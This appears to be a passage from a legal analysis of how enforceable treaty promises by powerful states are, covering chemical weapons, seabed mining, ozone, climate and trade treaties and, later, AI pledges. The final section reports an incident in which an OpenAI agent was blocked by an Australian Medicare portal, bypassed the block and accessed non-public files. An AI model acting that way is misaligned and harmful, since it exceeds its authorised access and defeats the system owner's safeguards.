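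The courts therefore could not remedy the injury, so the Marshall Islands lacked standing to sue. The trial judge had reached the same result for a different reason, finding that an order against one country could not cure a problem that depended on all the nuclear powers. Asking only for a declaration would not have helped, because the appeal judges held that American law allows one only where a court could also grant a remedy.

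Finally, the judges applied the political question doctrine, under which American courts leave certain decisions to Congress and the president. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, any one of which is enough. The appeal judges relied mainly on two, that the Constitution gives the decision to another branch and that no manageable legal standard exists. They wrote that ordering negotiations would put the judiciary "in the role of nanny to the executive".

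All three reasons concern how the American constitution divides power between judges, Congress and the president. The ICJ has no president or congress to defer to, and under the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The American government acknowledged in the case that the NPT is binding under international law and that a breach "may give rise to international legal remedies".

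Some of the American judges' reasoning about vagueness could still help a respondent in The Hague, but part of it conflicts with an ICJ ruling. The judges described the promise in which states "undertake" to pursue negotiations as "at most a hortatory directive", meaning mere encouragement. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ held that the same verb in the Genocide Convention means to give a formal promise and is not merely hortatory.

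### What happens after a judgment

A victory at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) would not have reopened the American courts to the claim. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. The US Supreme Court considered this phrase in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The ICJ had ruled in 2004 that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that it was not enforceable law in American courts. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, in August 2008.

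Article 94 also lets the winning state turn to the Security Council. The Council "may, if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment, so it has no duty to act. Nicaragua asked it to do so in 1986. Security Council Report's *S/18428* describes the draft resolution calling for "full and immediate compliance", which the United States vetoed that October. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, and France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully. That rule does not extend to Article 94, so a permanent member can veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself.

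A few days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but it could not compel anyone to comply. American policy did not change at once. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras two days before the judgment, and the money went ahead that autumn. Congress ended military aid in 1988, but the Iran-Contra scandal and a Central American peace plan explain that decision better than the Court's judgment does.

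The judgment still gave Nicaragua a claim for reparation that it could bargain with. After the Sandinistas lost the 1990 election, the National Assembly passed a law to preserve the judgment and the country's right to indemnification, according to the Nicaraguan magazine Envío. But the new government, which needed American aid, dropped the claim in 1991.

Nicaragua still saw value in litigation after the 1986 case. Pellet, one of its lawyers in that case, describes the ICJ as an element of its foreign legal policy, and he went on to represent it in disputes with Honduras, Costa Rica and Colombia. An unpaid judgment can also prove useful decades later. In 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to compensate the United Kingdom for the warships damaged in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused for more than forty years. In 1992, when it wanted normal relations and the gold that Britain was helping to withhold,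 it agreed to pay $2 million.

An unenforced ruling on Article VI would benefit a non-nuclear state mainly by proving a breach. A state entitled to take countermeasures could then do so with much less risk of having misread the article, and without needing a Security Council vote.

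## Promises by stronger states that were written to be checked

Much of the argument over Article VI of the NPT is about wording that gives a judge no measurable standard. Stronger states have accepted more exact duties in treaties on chemical weapons, seabed mining, the ozone layer and trade, and a vaguer one in the climate change treaty. Each of these treaties contains a promise that falls mainly on a few rich or heavily armed states and that weaker states had reason to care about when they joined, though none is unequal in the way the NPT is.

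### The deadline for destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its parties. The duty to destroy existing stocks fell only on the few states that had them, mainly Russia and the United States. Russia declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal analysis of what happened when the two states missed their deadlines. India and South Korea probably declared about 2,000 tons each.

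Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave possessor states ten years from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their chemical weapons. An annex required them to destroy 1% of their main stock within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. A state could ask to extend the final deadline, but "in no case" beyond 29 April 2012, fifteen years after entry into force. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, verified how much each state had destroyed.

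The smaller possessors mostly finished on or close to schedule. South Korea and India were given later deadlines and met them in 2008 and 2009. Albania had acknowledged 16 tons in 2003 and had to destroy them by 29 April 2007. Two days before the deadline, it told the OPCW that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished that July.

The United States and Russia had their deadlines extended to 2012, the latest date allowed, and still missed them. The OPCW reported that by the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its most dangerous category of chemical weapons, Russia 60% and Libya 54%. Libya's disposal plant had broken down shortly before the civil war of 2011, and UN sanctions then kept out the spare parts.

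In the *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties*, the American delegation itself spoke of the "likelihood" that both large possessors would miss the date, so nobody had to prove that they would be late. The argument was about whether they had an excuse. The OPCW's Director-General told the same conference that the delay had causes the treaty's negotiators had not anticipated.

In *Train Wreck*, the American law professor David Koplow (2013) rejected every possible legal excuse for the United States' delay in destroying its weapons. International law excuses a state when performance becomes impossible, when circumstances change fundamentally, or when an irresistible outside force intervenes. But the negotiators had foreseen that destruction might be slow and expensive, so they allowed extensions up to a set limit. Koplow also blamed most of the delay on American choices,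 such as adopting a new disposal technology at two sites and refusing to move weapons to plants that were already running. American diplomats seem to have known this, because they said that destruction was going as fast as "practicable" and avoided saying "possible".

The treaty's safety rules gave the United States a better defence. Article IV gives the highest priority to protecting people and the environment, and requires each state to follow its own national safety standards. If American standards ruled out destruction by 2012, the duty to follow them conflicted with the duty to meet the deadline. Koplow answered that a state must find a way to meet both, because otherwise a government could escape the deadline by passing strict enough safety laws.

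Koplow concluded that the United States was in material breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which can entitle other parties to suspend the treaty. It is very hard to deny that the United States was in breach, but it is less certain that the breach was material, because both the United States and Russia kept destroying weapons in front of inspectors. Rogelio Pfirter, a former head of the OPCW, had said that the treaty's success need not depend on any particular date. Koplow replied that the negotiators would hardly have written such a detailed timetable if the timing were secondary. He added that the remaining American and Russian stockpiles were each larger than any other party's entire original stockpile.

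### A missed date without a finding of breach

The CWC is much less exact about who decides whether a state has broken it. Koplow explains that it gives no OPCW body clear authority to find a violation, whereas the IAEA's Board of Governors can do so. During the negotiations, some developing countries wanted an international body to decide on violations, but the United States insisted that each state should judge for itself.

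No other party could take the United States to court without its consent. Article XIV, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*, allows states to refer a dispute to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The OPCW's Executive Council and Conference of the States Parties may ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but neither asked for one about the deadline.

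Article XII provides for sanctions. The Conference may restrict a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures, or bring a grave case to the General Assembly and the Security Council. It can restrict rights when the Executive Council has asked a state to correct a problem and the state hasn't done so in time. The Executive Council never made that request to the United States or Russia.

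On 1 December 2011 the Conference voted 101 to 1 to adopt the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). The decision attributes the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the three late states and never uses the word "breach". It required them to finish in the "shortest time possible". Each had to submit a detailed plan with its own completion date, report on progress at every regular session of the Council, and invite delegations to visit its plants and meet its officials. The Conference would review progress every year.

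Iran cast the only vote against the decision. It wanted the text to recognise non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a very short time limit for the remaining weapons. Iran had reason to embarrass the United States, which was accusing it of violating the NPT. But it had also suffered chemical attacks in its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and its description of the facts was accurate.

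Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. This met the U.S. Department of Defense's later commitment of 30 September 2023, but it was more than eleven years after the treaty deadline. By then, the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons.

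It is hard to tell how much the 2011 decision contributed, because the United States was already paying for the work and wanted to finish it. Still, the new dates and reports meant any further delay would be public. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* describes how Russia and Iran used the missed deadlines to discredit the American commitment to the treaty while the United States was trying to hold Syria and Russia to account under it.

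The parties treated Syria very differently. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of security agreements, recounts that Syria lost certain rights and privileges under the convention after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The Conference took that step in 2021. Syria had deceived inspectors and killed people, which was far worse than running a late but open destruction programme. But it was also a weaker state with few allies, and two cases are not enough to show which difference mattered more.

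### Seabed technology and the clause that never applied

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains the most enforceable promise of technology in any of the five treaties, at least in its original text. Part XI makes the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and creates an International Seabed Authority to license mining. The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, so that developing countries would share in the industry, but a few companies in industrial countries owned the necessary technology.

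Article 5 of the convention's Annex III dealt with that problem by requiring every mining contract to oblige the contractor to supply its technology to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms when the Authority asked. This duty applied only if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. A developing country that planned to mine an area reserved for such countries could benefit in the same way. The duty would lapse ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

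Either side could take a dispute over the price to binding commercial arbitration. If the arbitrators found the offer unfair, the contractor had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could impose penalties, which included fines and suspension of the contract. Other disputes over the duty went to compulsory settlement, and a special chamber of the new law of the sea tribunal could hear them. Because the duty fell directly on companies that wanted a licence, the Authority could have put pressure on them even if a veto blocked the Security Council or governments were unwilling to help.

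Industrial countries objected strongly to compulsory technology transfer. *Technology Transfer*, a page on the UNCLOS Debate website, describes the complaint that a firm with a breakthrough in mining technology would have to sell it to rivals or risk giving it away to the Enterprise, a direct competitor. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982 and listed compulsory technology transfer among his reasons. Most other industrial countries did not ratify the convention, and nearly all of the first sixty ratifications came from developing countries.

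Those sixty ratifications brought the convention into force in November 1994, but without the countries with the money and technology. In July 1994 the parties therefore agreed to rewrite Part XI. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) gives "a growing reliance on market principles" as one reason for the change and universal participation as its aim. The agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

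The *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI of the Convention*, reproduced online by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, ended the old rules on technology transfer by providing that Article 5 of Annex III "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments for help, and the governments "undertake to cooperate fully and effectively". A tribunal could find that a government that ignored such a request had broken this duty, but it could no longer order a company to hand over technology at a fair price.

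Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so nobody had broken the original promise or tested the arbitration clause. The clause failed before it could be tested, because the states whose companies would have had to perform it would not join the treaty. Developing countries gave up a strong right in exchange for a treaty with more members. They probably lost little, because that right bound almost none of the firms that mattered.

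### Finance for protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. Article 5 gave developing countries that consumed little of these chemicals ten more years than industrial countries to make the cuts. China and India still stayed out, because the substitutes were expensive and foreign companies owned the technology.

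The parties answered this objection in London in 1990 by creating a Multilateral Fund. It started with $160 million for three years and the promise of up to $80 million more if other large developing countries joined. Industrial countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses to share its own costs, so each can see what it owes. A committee of seven industrial and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

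The London amendment also changed Article 5 so that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises of finance and technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps may notify the protocol's secretariat that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The parties must consider the complaint at their next meeting. Until they decide what to do, nobody may start the non-compliance procedure against that country.

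This clause is a narrower and safer version of the plea that the other side broke its promise first. A developing country must give notice and show that it tried to comply, and the other parties then decide what happens, so it can't declare itself free to produce CFCs. The clause has served mainly as a threat, because the other parties have replenished the fund every three years.

The protocol also has an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which examines members' figures and recommends a response. Russia was nominally a contributor to the fund and, like other industrial countries, had to stop consuming CFCs by January 1996. In 1995 it warned that it would miss the deadline. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and linked outside funding to a timetable, and later stated explicitly that Russia had not complied in 1996. Donors helped pay to close the factories, and Russia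 ended CFC production in 2000.

Unlike the chemical weapons parties, the ozone parties said that a powerful state had failed to comply, and they kept helping it comply. That weakens the argument that the OPCW had to avoid saying this about the United States and Russia to keep them cooperating.

The fund's rules are weaker when a contributor doesn't pay. Russia and several other former Soviet states built up large arrears in the 1990s, and the remaining contributors continued without them. Unpaid contributions matter to a developing country only if the total falls short, which is when it can use the clause in Article 5.

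### A climate promise without a figure

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 copied the link but not the terms and procedure needed to check it. Under Article 4(7), the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" developed countries' performance of their own commitments on finance and technology. The text does not set a sum, shares or a date, and it creates no procedure for a developing country to claim that the money was inadequate and have the parties decide.

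Article 4(3) of the UN climate convention requires developed countries to provide "new and additional" money to cover developing countries' reporting costs and the extra costs of their other measures. But the parties have to agree on those costs first, and the convention does not define "additional". Article 14 allows states to agree in advance to have disputes decided by the ICJ or by arbitration, but very few have done so. A state that has not agreed can be required only to go through conciliation, which produces a recommendation.

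In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries set a goal, outside the treaty, of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020. The convention's parties took note of it in a decision the following year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, calculated that developed countries mobilised $83 billion in 2020 and passed $100 billion only in 2022.

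Even the size of the shortfall was open to argument, because nobody had agreed in advance what to count. The OECD counted loans at their full value, although borrowers must repay them, and put the 2014 flow at about $62 billion. In 2015 India's finance ministry examined the same kind of claim and found only $2.2 billion that it considered credible. The goal was also collective, so every contributor could blame the others for the gap. Setting an amount and a deadline was therefore not enough to show that any particular state had broken its word.

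### Technology transfer in the world trade system

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, the forum is powerful but the promise is vague. The WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, obliges members to protect patents and copyrights, which many poor countries saw as a concession to rich ones. In return, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least-developed members (Article 66.2).

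The word "shall" makes this a legal duty, but a modest one, because Article 66.2 doesn't say how large the incentives must be or how much technology should result. A government that offers a small tax break could argue that it has provided an incentive, even if no company uses it. Since 2003, developed countries have had to report every year on what they do. Poor countries have complained that many of the reported programmes are general aid or benefit countries that are not among the least developed.

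On paper, a least-developed country could have taken such a complaint to adjudication without the other side's consent. When the WTO opened in 1995, a member could obtain a panel of trade experts unless all members, including the complainant, agreed to refuse one. A standing Appellate Body of seven judges heard appeals, and rulings took effect almost automatically. If the losing state did not comply, the winner could get permission to suspend trade concessions up to a fixed value.

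These powers worked against strong states in ordinary trade disputes. Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies and obtained the right to retaliate. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay Brazilian cotton farmers about $147 million a year, and in 2014 it settled the dispute with a final payment of $300 million. Antigua and Barbuda, with a far smaller market, had less success. It won its case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 it obtained the right to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year. For years it threatened to use that right without obtaining a settlement it would accept.

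No least-developed country has brought a case under Article 66.2. These countries seldom bring WTO cases; Bangladesh's 2004 complaint about Indian duties on its batteries is the exception. Cost and dependence on aid partly explain the absence of cases under the article. Its wording explains much of the rest, because a claimant would have to persuade a panel that a rich country's incentives were too weak to count as incentives.

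The forum then stopped working properly. WTO members appoint judges to the Appellate Body by consensus, and the United States began blocking appointments in the 2010s. It complained that the judges exceeded their powers, missed their deadlines and created obligations that members had never accepted. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. Since then a losing state has been able to keep a panel's ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the case. Some members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

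### What made these promises checkable

The five treaties suggest that a pledge is easier to check if it has a measure of what the state owes, a date, a neutral fact-finder, a compulsory forum and a built-in consequence for failure. None of the treaties had all five features in a form that survived.

| Promise | Measure | Date | Neutral fact-finder | Compulsory forum | Built-in consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
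| Destroying chemical weapons | The whole declared stock | Ten years, at most fifteen | OPCW inspectors | None | Possible loss of treaty rights |
| Seabed technology, 1982 text | The technology used, at a fair price | On request | Arbitrators, for the price | Yes | Fines or suspension of the contract |
| Ozone fund | Each contributor's share of an agreed budget | Three-year periods | A joint committee | Only the parties' own meeting | Temporary protection for a developing country that lacked help |
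| Climate finance, Article 4(7) | None | None | None | None | A link to developing countries' duties, with no procedure |
| Trade incentives, Article 66.2 | None | None, but annual reports | None | Yes, though appeals have not worked since 2019 | Authorised trade retaliation |
| NPT, Article VI | None | "An early date", for ending the arms race | None | None | None |

The defined measure of compliance and the fixed deadline did the most to prevent argument. The United States could explain why it still had chemical weapons in May 2012, but it could not deny that it had them or that the deadline had passed. Under the trade agreement, by contrast, a claimant could reach a panel but would have struggled to show a breach. If a weaker state can obtain either a precise duty or access to a court, but not both, the precise duty is probably worth more.

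A deadline is of little use unless someone checks that it is met. Koplow's survey of other arms treaties includes the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which gave states nine months to destroy their stocks but provided no inspectors. No government reported difficulty meeting the deadline, but defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly kept and developed its weapons. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave the Soviet Union and the United States three years to eliminate a whole class of them and allowed each side to send inspectors to the other's territory. Both countries finished on time.

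The fact-finder need not be neutral if both sides have inspectors, as in the missile treaty. Most non-nuclear states could not inspect a nuclear power on equal terms, so they would need an international agency to inspect for them.

Consequences worked best when they applied automatically. Koplow includes unpaid UN dues in a separate list of clear American treaty violations. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly unless the Assembly excuses it. The United States came close to losing its vote at the end of 1999, after Congress had withheld money for years. Congress then released enough to keep it. This penalty is mild for a superpower, but no other state would have had to bring a case or organise a majority to impose it.

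### Whether strong states promise only what costs them little

A sceptic can explain much of this record without reference to how the promises were drafted. On this view, strong states accept exact duties only when little is at stake, and they never offered an exact promise about nuclear weapons.

The chemical weapons record gives some support. Koplow accepts that the remaining stocks had little military value and that neither large possessor gained any advantage from keeping them longer. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to begin destroying most of their stocks. Limits on nuclear weapons have often been undemanding too. When New START entered into force in February 2011, Russia had 1,537 deployed strategic warheads, already below the ceiling it had seven years to meet. When the seabed clause threatened something industrial countries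 did value, they stayed out until the other parties removed the clause.

Stronger states have made significant commitments that could be checked. The 1987 missile treaty required both superpowers to destroy modern weapons they had recently deployed at great expense and with great political difficulty. Destroying its chemical weapons cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. In the WTO, the United States accepted compulsory rulings on its farm subsidies and tariffs, and it sometimes lost.

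The stronger states seem to have wanted an equivalent check on other states in return. The United States accepted inspections of its missile bases because it could inspect Soviet ones, and accepted trade rulings because such rulings would also open foreign markets and protect American patents. Non-nuclear states have little comparable left to offer under the NPT because they have already given up nuclear weapons indefinitely.

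Strong states accepted quantities, dates and inspectors in several of these treaties, but were much less willing to let anyone else make the final ruling. The United States kept the OPCW from ruling on violations, and disabled the WTO's appeals process when it disliked the rulings. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The American government said that the WTO had no authority to review national security decisions, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges left to hear the case.

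The stakes of a treaty can also rise after a state has joined it. China ratified the Law of the Sea Convention in 1996, including its compulsory arbitration for many disputes. In 2013 the Philippines used that procedure to challenge Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to appoint an arbitrator. The convention provides for such refusals, so the president of the law of the sea tribunal filled the vacant seats and the case went ahead. In 2016 the arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines. China rejected the award and has not complied with it.

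## What frontier AI states already owe other states

The United States and China are currently the main frontier AI states, meaning states under whose jurisdiction developers build the most capable AI systems. Since 2024 they have joined several international pledges about AI, but few of these are legally binding, and none provides for a tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction. Both also have older duties under general international law, which apply regardless of any pledge about AI.

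### Promises about AI

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. According to Mishra, in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, the United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution urged governments to help developing countries benefit from AI. That July, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China and also passed without a vote, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both leading AI states have therefore endorsed sharing AI's benefits, but only in recommendations that set no amounts or dates.

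In the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, states agreed to cooperate "on a voluntary basis" in helping developing countries. The resolution also affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI in matters that the law governs. This affirmation creates no new duty, but a government that voted for it could not easily claim later that existing law does not cover AI.

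The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future, uses the stronger verb "commit". Governments committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly created both in 2025, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records, but neither can rule on whether a government has kept a promise. The Compact left funding for poorer countries' AI capacity voluntary.

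The Framework Convention on AI, a treaty produced by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it when it opened in September 2024. China did not take part in the negotiations. Signing does not make a state a party, and the convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. If two parties disagree about what it means, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

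The White House accord of September 2026 contains no promise to other states. President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. In 1974 the ICJ held that France was bound by its statements about what it would do, whereas the promises in the accord are ones companies made about their own conduct.

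That month the American government also announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The two governments used different names for the dialogue. As in Bolivia's case against Chile, a stated willingness to talk is not a commitment, so the announcement alone probably obliges neither side to continue.

| Promise | Legal status | Who benefits | Forum |
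|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Recommendations | Developing countries, in general terms | None that hears complaints |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Political commitment | All states, especially developing countries | A dialogue and a scientific panel |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force | People affected by AI | A conference of the parties, or negotiation |
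| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary | No other state directly | None for other states |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | Political, as announced | The two governments | The dialogue itself |

The AI texts written with developing countries in mind are not legally binding, so a developing country could not use them to enforce a claim to a share of AI's benefits. The one treaty mainly concerns how each party treats individuals.

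### What the Court held about climate change

General international law offers more to a state worried about harm. The ICJ set out two relevant duties in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025.

Frontier AI states, like all states, have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment. The International Court of Justice traced this duty to a 1941 arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. It also cited its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, in which it said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

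Some governments argued that this duty covers only direct harm by one state to another, which would exclude a process to which every country contributes. The Court disagreed, relying on a passage about the environment in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. In the text the United Nations circulated to the Assembly, the Court added that the combined acts of many states and companies can create a risk of significant harm, even if each state's share is hard to identify.

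The duty requires due diligence, so a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it need not succeed. A diligent state passes suitable laws and enforces them, seeks out scientific information and assesses risks in advance. Sometimes it must also notify and consult other states. It may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to disregard plausible signs of danger, and a state with greater resources must do more. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the risk was "indisputably established".

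Private companies cause much of the harm, but the Court did not think this excused governments. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate a company, so a claimant need not show that the company acted on the state's behalf.

The Court also said that non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires, so voluntary AI commitments could acquire some legal weight. If the White House and the leading companies agree that outside audits are a sensible precaution, the American government would find it harder to argue that a careful state has no reason to require them.

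The other duty is to cooperate to protect the environment. The Court derived it from the UN Charter and from states' environmental practice. States must make good-faith efforts to find forms of collective action, but they may choose the means and need not conclude a treaty. The Court also cautioned in the opinion, as Burroughs pointed out, that signing a treaty does not necessarily fulfill the duty.

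The Paris Agreement of 2015 says that developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to help poorer states, but it names no sum. The Court held that this is still a legal duty, and that the support must be enough to allow the parties to achieve the agreement's objectives, including its temperature goal. Judges could assess what is enough from what the richer states can afford and what the poorer ones need. So a court can give some content to a promise that names no amount, though here the Court had a treaty to interpret and a temperature goal to measure against. It also said that the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer states carry more of the burden, helps to interpret duties but does not create new ones.

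### The Assembly's follow-up

On 20 May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution welcoming the opinion (allAfrica, 2026). The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had earlier urged Vanuatu, the Pacific island state behind the resolution, to withdraw it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Governments Should Support Vanuatu’s UN Climate Resolution* (2026). The European Union had resisted broader readings of the opinion. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the American delegate objected to what she called inappropriate political demands about fossil fuels, and India abstained.

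The UN General Assembly draft *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), which sponsors tabled a week earlier, called on all states to comply with the duties the Court had identified. It recalled that states owe these duties *erga omnes*, to the whole international community. A state that breaches them may have to stop, promise not to repeat the breach and make reparation, if the claimant shows a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury.

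The Court had said that a state which loses one of its constituent elements, such as territory, does not necessarily cease to exist. The sponsors' draft went slightly further by affirming the "continuity of statehood" outright. *The Power of ‘Constructive Misreading’* (Green, 2026) discusses this step.

The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024, updated 2026) explains that the UN Secretary-General must now report on ways to advance compliance, and that the Assembly will return to the subject at its eighty-third session. The draft bars the report from implying that any particular state is responsible for a breach.

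### Whether the findings carry over to AI

The duty to prevent harm applied to other dangers before it applied to climate change. The Corfu Channel case was about naval mines, and the Court took part of its account of due diligence from Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. There is no obvious reason why a rule against letting one's territory be used to injure others should cover mines and smoke but not software. As with greenhouse gas emissions, private companies create much of the risk from AI, and people in other countries may suffer the harm.

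Lawyers are already applying due diligence to other new technologies, such as autonomous ships. EJIL:Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026) summarises an argument by Cedric Pfeiler about these ships. The state whose flag a ship flies must exercise effective control over it, which Pfeiler thinks is impossible without the ship's operating data. If that data is on a server in another country whose laws restrict its transfer, the flag state must make an arrangement with that country's government, because a private contract cannot override those laws. A government trying to supervise AI that runs on foreign servers would have a similar problem. However, the flag state's duty comes from the Law of the Sea Convention, and no comparable treaty makes a state responsible for controlling its AI.

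Burroughs points out that in 1996 the Court dealt with environmental harm from nuclear weapons through the law of warfare. That is a reason for caution about AI, since judges might prefer to apply each field's existing rules.

The opinion is about environmental harm, as is most of the practice behind it. When the International Law Commission drafted general articles on preventing cross-border harm in 2001, it covered only activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences". The articles might cover an AI system that shut down a foreign power grid, but they would not cover lost jobs or dependence on foreign AI companies.

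The closest comparison is probably with cyberattacks, and it does not help claimants much. Since 2015 governments have agreed at the UN, as a voluntary norm, that states "should not knowingly allow" their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts through computer networks. The Corfu Channel judgment had already stated much the same idea as law, but governments disagree about whether the duty is binding online.

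The strict standard of care is also hard to transfer to AI, because the Court relied on decades of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), which summarises governments' views, records an acknowledgement that nobody could yet predict the full range of opportunities and challenges. The new UN scientific panel may eventually give judges firmer evidence. Until then, they would probably apply an ordinary standard of due diligence, with some precaution for plausible risks.

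On balance, the duty to prevent harm should apply to AI that causes serious damage to people, property or essential computer systems abroad. The duty to cooperate might oblige a frontier AI state to discuss such dangers in good faith, but the case for that is weaker because the Court established the duty specifically for the environment. The findings on finance and technology do not carry over, because they rest on the Paris Agreement and no frontier AI state has accepted an equivalent agreement on AI.

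### An American AI agent on an Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, the American developer OpenAI was using one of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to research public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its request for some information, the agent bypassed the block and accessed non-public files.

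Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information involved in the breach included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The company did not tell the government until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

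OpenAI is a private company, and neither account suggests that the American government directed the agent. Australia therefore could not treat the intrusion as an act of the United States. It would have to argue that the United States failed to take reasonable care to stop a company under its jurisdiction from breaking into another government's systems, or to make sure the company promptly reported the intrusion.

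Australia would first have to show that the intrusion infringed one of its rights. Governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without damaging them violates its sovereignty, and the British government has said that no specific rule forbids it. International law does not clearly prohibit spying either. If an American intelligence agency had read the same files on purpose, many lawyers would see no breach, so it would be odd to hold the United States liable because a company did so by accident.

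The duty to prevent harm also applies only to significant harm. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told the public that the impact was "relatively minor". His reassurance was probably accurate, but American lawyers would quote it to argue that the harm was not significant.

Australia would also need evidence that in June the American government knew, or should have known, that such agents might break into foreign systems, and that it neglected precautions a careful government would have taken. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court let the United Kingdom rely on inference because the proof lay in territory that Albania controlled. Australia could ask to do the same, since OpenAI holds the agent's records. But the intrusion came before July, when an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the danger much more obvious. The American government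 would have a weaker excuse if another incident occurred now.

The twelve-week delay is the strongest part of the complaint. According to the climate opinion, due diligence can include notifying other states of risks from planned activities. Nobody planned this intrusion, though, so Australia would have to argue that the United States should have required companies to report such incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why Australia's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported delays in Canberra as well, which would make it harder to claim that OpenAI's silence caused a loss.

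Australia would probably lose on these facts. Its case would be much stronger if an agent had disabled a hospital's systems after the American government had received repeated warnings and done nothing.

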